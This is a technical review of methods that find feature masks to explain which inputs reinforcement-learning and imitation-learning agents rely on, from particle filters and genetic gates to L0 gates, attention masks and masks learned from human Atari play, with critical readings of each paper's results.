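Without such tests, it is unclear whether the maps selected for leopards respond to the animals or to quirks of the photographs. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, cut a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from the centre of each Caltech 101 image, too small for a person to tell what the object was. A classifier given only these patches identified the right category 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. It distinguished cars from animals 72.6 percent of the time. After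 training on Caltech patches, it did little better than guessing on patches of cars and animals from three other collections, so it had probably learned quirks of the Caltech photographs.

Model and Shamir's classifier used hand-designed measurements of texture, edges and brightness, so their result does not show that VGG-16's maps detect the same quirks. But if some maps do, they could help predict reward, and the filter could select them. The new photographs in Blakeman and Mareschal's test would not reveal this, because they came from the same collection.

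## How can masks be found by running the agent with different ones?

The particle filter scores a mask by how well the agent predicts its return. Other methods let the agent act with the mask and count the reward, so in the catching game a mask that leaves out the paddle's position would score badly at once. These methods need more experience, because a mask scored by its reward usually needs at least one episode of its own, while the particle filter can score 250 masks on the same few frames.

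### Evolving the gates of a hidden layer

Chang, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Genetic-Gated Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searched for masks with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate masks by a process modelled on natural selection. For Atari games, they put the mask on the actor's last hidden layer, which has 512 units. Each unit produces a single number computed from the whole output of the convolutional layers, rather than a feature map, so switching one off removes information about a mixture of patterns and places.

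The population holds 64 masks, and each entry has an 80 percent chance of starting as 1. The 64 actors share the same weights and differ only in their masks. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, all the actors use the "elite" mask, the best of the previous generation, for 500 steps each, while ordinary actor-critic training adjusts the weights. In the second, each actor plays 20 episodes with its own mask, while the weight updates still use the elite mask. A mask's fitness is its average score over those episodes.

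At the end of each generation, selection picks the fittest masks as parents. Crossover combines entries from two parents with a probability of 80 percent, and mutation changes entries at random with a probability of 3 percent. The fittest mask survives unchanged as the new elite. Unlike the particle filter, this search can improve a good mask by changing part of it.

The method beat A2C, the same agent without gates, in 39 of 50 Atari games, tied in three and lost in eight, despite training on 200 million frames to A2C's 320 million. The score rose from 368.5 to 852.9 in Breakout but fell from 95.8 to 7.2 in Boxing. The results also list 23.0 for Pong, where the largest possible winning margin is 21, so the individual scores call for some caution. In a comparison covering only the first 40 million frames, the agent with random masks instead of evolved ones did little better than the baseline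 and sometimes worse, so selection did affect the score. In the peer reviews NIPS published for *Genetic-Gated Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer objected that the experiments do not make clear why the method works so well on Atari.

The gates were used for exploration, so a winning mask doesn't necessarily mark relevant features. Gradient training can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves, even if a very different one would earn more. A new mask changes the policy abruptly, and if the changed policy scores better, training continues from there. In Breakout, the elite changed 24 times in 26 generations, and in Gravitar 49 times in 51. These counts don't suggest that the search settled on one set of units, though successive elites may share most of their entries. In Venture, where the agent earned no points, the elite never changed.

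The weights also adapt to the elite mask. A unit that the mask switches off passes nothing to the action output, so training cannot tune its connection to that output, and the agent learns to choose actions using the remaining units. It may come to depend on those units because the mask kept them, and an equally good agent might have learned to use a different set.

### One policy for every mask

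A network trained mostly with one mask may do badly with another just because the input is unfamiliar. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine avoided much of this problem by training a single policy under all possible masks.

The agents learn by behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. Suppose the recordings of a human driver show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The network can predict braking accurately from the light. But when the network drives, the light comes on only if the network brakes, so a network that relies on the light never starts braking. This error, in which the policy treats an effect of the expert's actions as their cause, is called causal confusion. Without the dashboard in its input, the network has to predict braking from the pedestrians,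 and it drives better.

The recordings alone may not be enough to detect the mistake. In MountainCar, a task in which a car has to climb a hill, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the two variables that determine the expert's choice. The previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two true causes. Selecting features by how well they predict the expert's next action would therefore favour the previous action over one of the causes.

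Let X be the list of n features, G a binary mask with n entries, and f a network with weights φ. The policy under mask G is

π_G(X) = f_φ([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and the square brackets join them into one input. At each training step, the algorithm draws a mask, with all 2ⁿ masks equally likely, and adjusts φ to reduce

E_G[ℓ(f_φ([X ⊙ G, G]), A)]

Here A is the expert's action, ℓ is the prediction error, and E_G is the average over masks.

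The network receives the mask G along with the masked features so that it can distinguish a removed feature from one whose value is zero. This also lets the network learn a different rule for each mask, but it means that the policy can respond to the mask itself.

In the catching game, a policy trained under all masks could switch to roundness when it loses the redness map, but the agent that follows red could not. A high score therefore indicates that the kept features are enough for a good policy, but not that an ordinary agent, trained with every feature on, relies on them. The evidence about dropped features is stronger, because the masked policy doesn't receive them and so can't rely on them.

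### Searching with a linear score

To find the best mask, de Haan and colleagues run one episode with a randomly drawn mask, record the total reward R, and fit a linear model to all the results so far:

R(G) ≈ w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ + b

The next mask keeps feature i with probability 1/(1 + exp(−wᵢ/τ)), where a smaller τ makes the choice less random. Features that seem to raise the reward therefore appear more often in later masks. After the last episode, the algorithm returns the most probable mask, which keeps every feature with a positive weight.

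A second version scores masks using the expert's answers instead of rewards. It runs the policy with random masks, finds the states where the policy's action varies most with the mask, and asks the expert what to do there. A mask scores well if the policy using it chooses the same actions as the expert.

The linear model scores 2ⁿ masks with only n + 1 numbers, but its weights can be misleading, as two cases from the catching game show. In both, the return is 1 for a catch and 0 for a miss, and the policy has learned to do its best with any mask. In the first case, paddle position is on, and either roundness or redness is enough. In the second, roundness is off, and the agent needs both redness and paddle position. The table shows the least-squares fit for each case when the four combinations of the two maps that vary occur equally often.

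| Maps kept | Return if either map is enough | Return if the agent needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only one, whichever it is | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted weight of each map | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fitted constant b | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The weights are identical, so they can't show whether the maps can replace each other or only work together. The search would also keep both roundness and redness, even though one of them would be enough.

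### What the search recovered

De Haan and colleagues tested the method on MountainCar, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and on three Atari games modified to show the previous action as a number on the screen. For the games, they first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It is trained so that each number tends to represent a separate factor, such as the position of the ball. The masks had 30 entries for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown.

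After tens of episodes on MountainCar and Hopper, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained without the previous action. The final masks kept the true causes and dropped the previous action. On Pong and UpNDown, the policy found by the search matched one trained on images without the number, and on Enduro it did better than ordinary cloning. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

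To see what the Pong mask had kept, the researchers also replaced the dropped numbers with random values and rebuilt the image. The ball and paddles stayed the same while the printed digit changed. With a random mask that dropped as many numbers, the ball and paddles changed too.

The result depends on features that separate the causes from everything else. When de Haan and colleagues used a fixed rotation to mix MountainCar's three variables, the reward after 30 episodes fell from −137 to −145. With 20 expert queries, it fell from −140 to −165.

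Others have questioned whether the method works beyond its original tests. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, point out that the test environments were simplified and that the misleading variable had been added by hand. Park and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, tried the method on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. Without any mask search, it averaged 71.7 on a scale where random play is 0 and human play is 100, while ordinary behavioral cloning averaged 73.2. A search over 100 episodes, tested on six of the games, helped only slightly.

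Park and colleagues suggest that the β-VAE failed to separate the factors in the images. The public code covered only MountainCar, so they wrote their own version. Their policy did no better than chance until they also trained the β-VAE to predict actions. The poor results may therefore be due more to the encoder than to the search.

Papers also disagree about the cause of the failure. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes it to limited data and to covariate shift, the difference between the states in the demonstrations and those the policy reaches on its own. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a case in which copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so more data would not remove the shortcut. If limited data is the cause, a larger set of demonstrations could change which features the policy relies on, and a mask would depend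 on the particular training set as much as on the task.

### Changing the starting state instead

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) compute a mask by starting the expert's demonstrations from random states and looking for statistical dependence in the recordings. Their method does not require rewards, expert queries, or running the policy with different masks.

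Midway through a demonstration, almost everything is correlated because it shares a past. At the first step there is no past, and the researchers have set the physical state themselves. The algorithm keeps a feature if at least one state variable, such as the angle of a pole, is related both to the feature's first value and to an action that the expert takes within the next few steps. Otherwise it drops the feature. A display of the previous action fails this test, because no action precedes the first step and the display starts at a random value. (Pfrommer and colleagues write 1 for a dropped feature and 0 for a kept one.)

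As the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the algorithm provably keeps every feature that affects the expert's actions. The proof assumes that causal relationships stay the same over time, that the expert uses only features that reflect the physical state, that it reacts within a fixed number of steps, and that the probabilities meet some technical conditions. Random starts also preserve every correct exclusion that natural starts would allow, and in some systems they add more.

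The guarantee does not cover features that the algorithm keeps. In the catching game, the circle's position affects both the redness map and the expert's moves, so the algorithm would keep redness even if the expert relied only on shape. A policy trained on the kept features could then learn to follow red.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The images included a coloured square showing the previous action, and the encoder produced three features from them. Using 1,000 expert demonstrations, the algorithm dropped only the feature that represented the square. The resulting policy did almost as well as one trained with the square painted over. A gap remained on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm, probably because the encoder did not fully separate the features.

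### A mask for a two-armed robot

In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied de Haan and colleagues' method to a much larger set of features. They started with the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that uses a camera image and the robot's joint positions to plan the next 100 steps of movement at once. They call the masked version Causal-ACT.

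A simulated robot has to pick up a red cube with its right arm and pass it to its left. Six other cubes are always in the same places during training but are absent during testing. Ordinary ACT succeeded in 89 percent of episodes with the extra cubes and 23 percent without them, so its policy depended on objects irrelevant to the task.

The encoder, a convolutional network called ResNet-18, produces 512 feature maps, each a 15-by-20 grid of numbers. Causal-ACT's mask has an entry for each of these 153,600 numbers, so unlike a mask over whole feature maps, it can keep a pattern in one part of the image and drop it elsewhere. The encoder continues to learn while the masks vary.

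The table shows success rates without the extra cubes, averaged over three training runs with 50 test episodes each. (The paper's text gives 0.88 for Causal-ACT's overall success, but in its table that is the rate for touching the cube.)

| Policy | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Passed it to the other arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Causal-ACT, mask found by search | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
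| Causal-ACT, random mask | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Causal-ACT, all-ones mask | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| ACT trained with one to six cubes, varied in colour and position | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

A random mask raised success from 0.23 to 0.48, about two-fifths of the full improvement. That part of the gain came from training under random masks and required no search. The agent touched and lifted the cube about as well with a random mask as with the chosen one. Almost all of the difference was in the transfer, which the agent completed after 59 percent of lifts with a random mask and 98 percent with the chosen one.

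Chen and colleagues do not report how much the success rate varies between random masks, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from identifying useful features. If the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time with some random masks and 20 percent with others, trying several and keeping the best could produce a similar gain without showing which entries matter.

They also do not say whether the search episodes included the extra cubes. In de Haan and colleagues' tasks, the previous action becomes misleading as soon as the policy chooses its own actions, so an ordinary episode exposes the problem. The extra cubes never move, so a policy that depends on them performs no worse while they are present, and the rewards would do little to favor masks that exclude them. If the search ran without the cubes, it had access to the test conditions, which ordinary ACT did not.

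Dropping the distracting features is not enough for this kind of task. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes training ACT to put an object into a container, then adding similar-looking objects and containers to the scene. Success fell from 98.5 to 39.5 percent with a fixed container, and from 99.7 to 14.0 percent when the container's position varied. Training with artificial distractors made the policy's internal state almost insensitive to them, but when the container's position varied, the policy placed only 66.3 percent of the objects it had lifted. Another policy was slightly more sensitive to distractors but represented the container's position more clearly, and it placed every object it had lifted. The object matters most during picking and the container during placing, so Causal-ACT's fixed mask has to keep the features for both.

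### Why the all-ones mask failed

The all-ones mask gives the policy every feature, but the policy succeeded only 2 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it received too much irrelevant information and had not been trained in this condition. The lack of training is the better explanation. Ordinary ACT also receives all 153,600 numbers, but it touched the cube in 87 percent of episodes, compared with 10 percent for Causal-ACT with the all-ones mask.

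During training, each mask entry was 1 with a probability of one half. The number of kept entries averaged 76,800 with a standard deviation of only 196, so almost every mask kept between 76,200 and 77,400. The all-ones mask keeps twice as many, which gives the later layers a much larger total input than they received in training. Dropout, a common training method that also switches off random units, usually rescales the remaining units to prevent this. Park and colleagues' own method also rescales, but Causal-ACT's published algorithm does not. The policy also receives the mask as a second input, and the all-ones mask is just as different there from the masks used in training.

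The all-ones mask causes less trouble when masks are small, because the policy sees it more often in training. MountainCar's mask has three entries, so one training mask in eight is all ones, and there the all-ones mask did better than ordinary cloning. It also did better on UpNDown, where a random draw would almost never set all 50 entries to 1, so an unfamiliar mask does not always ruin a policy. Running Causal-ACT with the all-ones mask and the extra cubes in place would help explain its failure, because if it failed there too, the missing cubes could not be the cause. Without that test, the 0.02 should not count as a measure of the harm done by irrelevant features.

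### Fifty episodes for 153,600 entries

Causal-ACT's search used 50 episodes, one for each mask. The linear model therefore had to estimate 153,600 weights from 50 rewards. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit those rewards equally well, and the choice among them depends on the fitting procedure.

Entries of the final mask therefore can't be interpreted individually. If an entry has no effect on the robot, its estimated weight is as likely to be positive as negative, depending on which episodes included it. If nine in ten entries had no effect, the final mask would still keep about 69,000 of those. An entry that did matter could easily get a negative weight, because about 76,800 other entries were on in the same episode.

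The mask as a whole can still be useful because it tends to keep entries that were on more often in successful episodes. The 150 test episodes support its advantage over a random mask. Repeating the search on the same trained network would show whether any part of the mask is stable. Two unrelated masks that each keep half the entries would match on about half of all entries, so only agreement well above that level would suggest that the search had found particular features. A mask with one entry per feature map would be easier to estimate, but with 50 episodes there would still be about ten weights to estimate for every reward.

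## How can masks be learned by gradient descent?

Causal-ACT's search used only one number from each episode, the reward. Gradient descent gets far more information from each example, because backpropagation computes which way to adjust every mask entry. But an entry that must be 0 or 1 cannot be adjusted slightly, so researchers usually train a softened mask. Some build the mask into the agent, and some fit it to an agent that is already trained. Others train it together with a new network that predicts recorded actions, so the mask shows which features the new network uses rather than which ones the agent uses.

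### Why a 0-or-1 choice has no useful gradient

Suppose each mask entry is 1 when its trainable score is positive and 0 otherwise. Raising a score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the entry at 1, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. The same is true at every score except zero, where the entry jumps from 0 to 1.

*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) compares several ways around this problem. One is to set each mask entry h randomly to 1 or 0, with a probability p of being 1 that depends on the entry's score. The network runs with these entries and produces an error L, and (h − p)L estimates the gradient for that score. The estimate is correct on average, but L also depends on all the other random entries, so a single estimate is very noisy, much like a reward earned with a random mask.

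The straight-through estimator is simpler. The network computes its error with the hard 0-or-1 mask, but backpropagation treats the threshold as if it passed the score through unchanged. If a larger mask entry would lower the error, training raises its score. The resulting gradient is biased. Its sign is right for a single layer of gates, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed when the gradient passes through more hidden layers.

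In their test on handwritten digits, 2,000 gates switched the units of a hidden layer on and off. The straight-through network misclassified 1.39 percent of the test images, compared with 1.89 percent for the network that used random draws. The straight-through method remains common, but it can perform poorly. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), accuracy stayed below about 93 percent with the simplest straight-through estimator in the hidden layer, but exceeded 98 percent with another estimator.

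*The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) replaces the hard choice with a soft one. For a single gate, the method adds random noise to the score, divides the sum by a number called the temperature, and passes the result through a sigmoid, a smooth curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The gate's value then changes smoothly with its score, so ordinary backpropagation works. A low temperature pushes most values close to 0 or 1, but none reaches 0, so every feature still passes some information.

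### Making the mask small

Nothing described so far rewards switching a feature off during training. A common remedy is to add a mask-size penalty to the error, and how the penalty measures size matters.

An L1 penalty adds up the mask's values, while an L0 penalty counts the entries that are not zero. Over four feature maps, the masks (1,1,0,0) and (0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5) both have an L1 penalty of 2, but their L0 penalties are 2 and 4. The mask (0.1,0.1,0.1,0.1) has an L1 penalty of only 0.4. If the next layer is still learning, it can make up for the small values with larger weights, so the L1 penalty falls without any loss of information.

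The L0 penalty avoids this, but a count has no useful gradient either. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, solved the problem with hard-concrete gates. They stretch the soft gate's range a little beyond 0 and 1, then cut off whatever falls outside. Let a be the gate's score, u a random number between 0 and 1, and β the temperature:

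s = sigmoid((a + log(u/(1 − u)))/β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The constants 1.2 and −0.1 stretch the range so that it runs from −0.1 to 1.1. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) gives these constants and β = 2/3 as the usual settings. With a = 0, a draw of u = 0.1 gives s = 0.036. Stretching turns this into −0.057, so the gate is exactly 0. A draw of u = 0.3 gives s = 0.219 and a gate of 0.163.

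The probability that the gate is open at all has a simple formula, and it changes smoothly with the score:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(a − β log(0.1/1.1)) = sigmoid(a + 1.60)

Training minimises the error plus λ times the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of these probabilities. After training, the noise is removed and each gate takes the fixed value min(1, max(0, 1.2 × sigmoid(a) − 0.1)). The table gives this value for three scores.

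| Score a | Chance of exactly 0 | Chance of a value in between | Chance of exactly 1 | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 |

A gate with a score of −3 still opens in about one draw in five. Without those draws, it would stay at 0, get no gradient from the error, and never reopen. A gate can finish training at a value such as 0.5, so the final mask may not be binary.

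Louizos and colleagues designed their gates to make networks smaller and faster, and researchers still use them for that purpose. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026) applies them to models of how materials behave, partly because a model with fewer active parameters is easier to interpret. In convolutional layers, Louizos and colleagues gave each feature map one gate, shared by all its positions, so the gates form a mask over the feature maps.

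Hard-concrete gates applied to the catching agent with the fallback should keep paddle position and the background and close either roundness or redness. Closing one of those two maps lowers the penalty by λ without raising the error, while closing both would make the agent miss. Which one stays open depends on noise in training. De Haan and colleagues' linear score would keep both. A map stays only if losing it would raise the error by more than λ, so a researcher can make any map look dispensable by raising λ far enough.

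The game-playing agents described below use plain sigmoid masks instead. These masks are spatial, so they select places in the image rather than kinds of pattern.

### Masks inside the agent

*Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) introduces Mask-Attention A3C, which adds two masks to A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that trains many copies of an agent in parallel. The network's shared early layers feed a policy branch and a value branch. In each branch, a small convolutional layer followed by a sigmoid produces a mask, a single grid of values between 0 and 1 that multiplies all of the branch's feature maps. The network recomputes the masks for every frame, and the layers that produce them are trained on the same rewards as the rest of the agent.

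Since the branches have different jobs, their masks can differ, and in the examples that Itaya and colleagues show, they do.

| Game | Policy mask | Value mask |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | The area around Pac-Man, then remaining cookies that it goes on to eat | The whole screen at first, shrinking as the cookies disappear |
| Space Invaders | The area around the cannon and the invaders that it shoots | All the invaders, shrinking as their number falls |
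| Seaquest | The oxygen gauge when oxygen is low, but not once it is full | The whole gauge when it is full, shrinking as oxygen runs out |

The policy mask tends to cover what matters for the next move, and the value mask covers the sources of future points. Selective Particle Attention scores its masks by value prediction alone, so it would tend to find masks like those in the value column.

With both masks, the mean score in Seaquest rose from 2,728 to 6,702, because only this version learned to come up for air. Scores changed less in the other games, rising from 4,573 to 5,314 in Ms. Pac-Man and falling slightly in Breakout and Beamrider. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so the Seaquest result could reflect a single run that learned to surface by luck.

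To check that the policy mask mattered, Itaya and colleagues inverted it in the trained agent, replacing each value with 1 minus that value. The mean score fell by more than 90 percent in all six games. In Breakout it fell from 640 to 1.8, close to the 1.2 from random play. The policy therefore depends on the mask, but the drop overstates how well the mask picks out the important places. As with Causal-ACT's all-ones mask, the unfamiliar input alone could have ruined the agent's play.

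In another test, the researchers pasted a full oxygen gauge into the picture as the submarine in Seaquest was about to refill. The policy mask stopped highlighting the gauge in the next frame shown, but the submarine kept rising for two frames. It went down in the following two, when the value mask covered the whole gauge. This match in timing is odd because the value branch doesn't choose actions. The network's shared layers include a memory of earlier frames, which may have delayed the response. At least in this one sequence, the policy mask at a given moment did not fully account for the action at that moment.

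The masks describe the trained agent because its actions are computed through them. They don't describe an ordinary A3C agent, which might have learned to rely on other things. A low value in a soft mask doesn't mean that the location is unimportant. The position of the highlighted areas can also mislead. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham, 2025) proposed a different attention design because existing masks can be displaced from the objects in the image.

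### A mask for a finished agent

Someone who wants to understand an existing agent cannot retrain it with a mask inside. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a separate network, SSINet, to mask each image before the agent sees it. They trained SSINet to keep as little of the image as possible while the agent still chooses nearly the same action as it would from the original.

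Let π be the agent's policy, sᵢ an image and mᵢ its mask. The loss has one term for each condition:

L = Σᵢ [½‖π(mᵢ ⊙ sᵢ) − π(sᵢ)‖² + α‖mᵢ‖₁]

The first term is half the squared difference between the two actions, and the second is an L1 penalty with strength α = 0.04. The researchers trained an agent, recorded 50,000 images with the actions it chose, and then froze the agent. SSINet reuses the agent's encoder, so this stage trains only the decoder, which turns the encoder's features into a mask. The frozen agent can't adapt its weights to a faint mask, which removes the main weakness of the L1 penalty.

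The balance between the terms is hard to judge from the formula. In the main test, a simulated car called Duckiebot follows a lane, and its actions are two numbers that set speed and steering. If both run from −1 to 1, the first term can't exceed 4. Each image has 19,200 pixels, so if the penalty added up their mask values, it would be 7.7 for keeping 1 percent of the image, and a blank mask would always have a lower total. The program presumably averages over pixels. In that case, the penalty for keeping the whole image is 0.04, so a successful mask could still shift the actions by as much as 0.28 in a typical frame (the root mean square). The actual differences may be much smaller, and Shi and colleagues report that the actions were almost the same.

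For the car, the masks kept the white line at the edge of the road and the dashed yellow line in the centre. Raising α narrowed the masks to the inner sides of the lines and the parts nearest the car. Masking turns pixels black, and in Tennis one of the objects that mattered was already black, so masking it changed nothing. Shi and colleagues added a small value to every pixel so that masking the object would change the image.

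The agent earned a higher average return with masked images than with the originals on nine of the ten maps. The researchers take this as evidence that the masks keep what matters and filter out the rest. But if the improvement is real, the masks changed the agent's actions, which weakens the claim that they explain how it acts on the original images. For example, if scenery distracts the agent, a mask that hides the scenery improves its driving but also hides a feature that affects its choices, which an investigator would want to find.

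### Measuring overlap and background

Shi and colleagues compared masks quantitatively by marking the right edge line and the centre line by hand as the "true" features and counting everything else as background. The feature overlapping rate is the share of the true features' area that the mask keeps, and the background elimination rate is the share of the background that it removes. Neither rate means much alone, because a mask that keeps everything gets a perfect overlapping rate and a mask that keeps nothing gets a perfect elimination rate.

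They then trained SSINet with different values of α for the same agent and compared each mask's rates with the agent's return when using that mask. For four maps, the table gives R², the share of the variation in return that a straight-line fit explains.

| Measure | Empty | Corner | U-turn | Zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background elimination | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.006 | 0.017 |
| Feature overlap | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.367 | 0.271 |
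| Product of the two | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.760 | 0.504 |

A mask that keeps the lines and removes the background therefore tends to let this agent drive well. The measures still depend on a person's idea of what a driver should look at. If an agent steered by the grass, an accurate mask would keep the grass and score badly on both rates.

This matters when comparing training algorithms. Agents trained with SAC and TD3 drove worse than the one trained with PPO. Their masks overlapped almost all of the lines but kept much of the background. Shi and colleagues conclude that attention to the background harmed those agents, but the masks may have kept more background because SSINet had more trouble finding a small mask for these agents. A similar doubt applies to a failure on unfamiliar maps, where the mask moved from the white line to a lake and grass just before the car got stuck. SSINet had apparently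 been trained only on images from the simplest map, so the lake was new to both the mask network and the agent.

In a further test, new agents learned Atari games from masked pixels only. In Enduro, they averaged 2,755 points with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with masks made by blurring parts of the image, and 820 with masks made from gradients. The ranking was the same in Seaquest and Space Invaders. This shows that SSINet's masks retained more of what a new agent needs to learn the games, but the test did not measure which features the original agent used.

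SSINet's mask describes how a trained agent responds to partly blacked-out images. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) also explains an already trained policy, but produces a separate mask for each available action.

### Masks learned from recorded play

*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) presents a method that needs only recordings of play, so it works for people as well as agents. The recordings cover six Atari games, with three to six hours of play per game from four people and a matching amount from trained agents. An encoder turns four successive frames into 32 feature maps on a grid of 21 by 21 cells. One network produces a mask over the 441 cells, and a second network, trained jointly with the first, predicts the player's action from the masked features.

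The mask network takes the desired mask size as an input, and the loss penalises masks that exceed it. For the first 100 passes through the data, the loss also penalises masks that are too small, with a weight that gradually decreases. Krauss and Yairi note that without any control on its size, the mask would let all the information through, since more information helps prediction.

A size limit alone doesn't produce values near 0 and 1, because the predictor can learn to amplify what a faint mask lets through. Krauss and Yairi prevented this by filling the masked places with features from another, randomly chosen state. Let F be the features and M the mask of the state whose action the network has to predict, and let F′ and M′ be those of the other state. The network receives

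F ⊙ M + F′ ⊙ √((1 − M) ⊙ (1 − M′))

The table shows how much of each state passes through at a cell that the other state's mask leaves out (M′ = 0).

| Mask value M | Share of the right state's features | Share of the other state's features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

If a mask value is 0.1, amplifying the signal by ten would also amplify the unrelated features blended in from another state. A small value counts toward the size limit but gives the predictor little usable information, so training tends to push each value toward 0 or 1. When Krauss and Yairi left out the blending, fewer values ended up near 0 or 1. The factor (1 − M′) keeps the important parts of the other state out of the mixture.

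Blending also replaces an unchanging background with an identical copy, so closing the background cells does not change the network's output. This is true even of a network that would fail if those cells were set to zero, as the catching agent does.

Krauss and Yairi trained new action predictors on masks of several sizes to measure how much of the grid is needed to predict the agent's actions. The table shows the share of the grid at which accuracy reached 97 percent of its maximum. The last column comes from a later experiment with masked agents.

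| Game | Share needed for agents' actions | Share needed for people's actions | Score of an agent given the human mask (unmasked agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 6.5% | 7.8% | 0.79 |
| Freeway | 2.4% | 2.0% or less | 0.99 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 11.2% | 6.6% | 1.69 |
| Seaquest | 5.4% | 2.0% or less | 0.86 |
| Space Invaders | 5.9% | 3.3% | 1.10 |
| Riverraid | 6.4% | 4.8% | 1.17 |

In five of the six games, predicting people's actions required fewer cells than predicting agents' actions. Shrinking the mask also reduced accuracy about twice as much for agents as for people, although the uncertainty is large. Krauss and Yairi conclude that agents spread their attention more widely. The evidence is indirect, because a predictor may capture only the simpler part of a player's decisions. They suspect there was too little human play in Riverraid to find stable patterns. Their test frames came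 from the same games and players as the training frames, which probably raised the accuracies.

### Training new agents with the human masks

Krauss and Yairi next trained agents from scratch on features masked with the human masks, at an average mask value of 16 percent. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent with all the features scores 1, the masked agents averaged 1.10. The difference from the unmasked agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.238), and its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.24 below them to 0.44 above. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for all of the apparent gain, since the other five games average 0.98. The result supports the claim that the places the masks keep are sufficient for an agent to learn about as well as it would from the whole screen.

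Agents with the inverted mask averaged 0.68, significantly less than those with the human mask (p = 0.018), even though the inverted mask had an average value of 84 percent. This is a fairer control than inverting the mask of a trained agent, because these agents could adapt to the mask throughout training. It is also lenient, because Krauss and Yairi set values below 0.1 to zero in the human mask but describe no such cut-off for the inverse. A cell with a value of 0.95 in the human mask would therefore still pass 5 percent of its signal to the inverted agent, which could learn to amplify it. In Freeway, the inverted mask did no harm. Agents whose masks followed predictions of where people look did worst, at 0.52.

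These masks describe a new predictor that imitates the player's choices, not the player directly, and the predictor may use different clues to reach the same action. In the catching game, a predictor trained on recordings of the agent that follows red could learn to predict that agent's moves from shape. Krauss and Yairi also warn that the mask network takes every full frame as input, so the parts it removes can still influence which parts it keeps.

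### One mask for each source of reward

A single mask combines the features the agent uses for all its goals. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead learns a separate mask for each part of the reward. In the Atari game Gopher, for example, the agent earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole, and each of these rewards has its own mask. Penalties keep the masks small and discourage overlap between them.

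Q-Mask and R-Mask use the masks differently. In Q-Mask, the agent predicts each part of its return from the matching masked input and chooses actions using the sum of these predictions, so the masks show which features the agent uses. In R-Mask, the agent chooses actions from the full input while a network predicts the immediate reward from the masked inputs, so the masks show which features the reward predictor uses.

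When the R-Mask agent acted on masked input, it chose the same action as it did on the full input in 84.6 percent of cases in Gopher, but only 65.8 percent in Ms. Pac-Man. A mask can include what is needed to predict the next reward and still leave out something the agent needs to choose its next action.

Putting the mask in the agent's path can hurt the agent's performance. In Ms. Pac-Man, Q-Mask's size measure fell to 0.0003 of the full input, apparently leaving the agent with too little to see. Its best score was 19.8, compared with 29.9 for a version without the penalties on size and overlap. In Gopher, R-Mask's masks also looked cleaner to the researchers, who suspected that Q-Mask had linked rewards to the changing score display.

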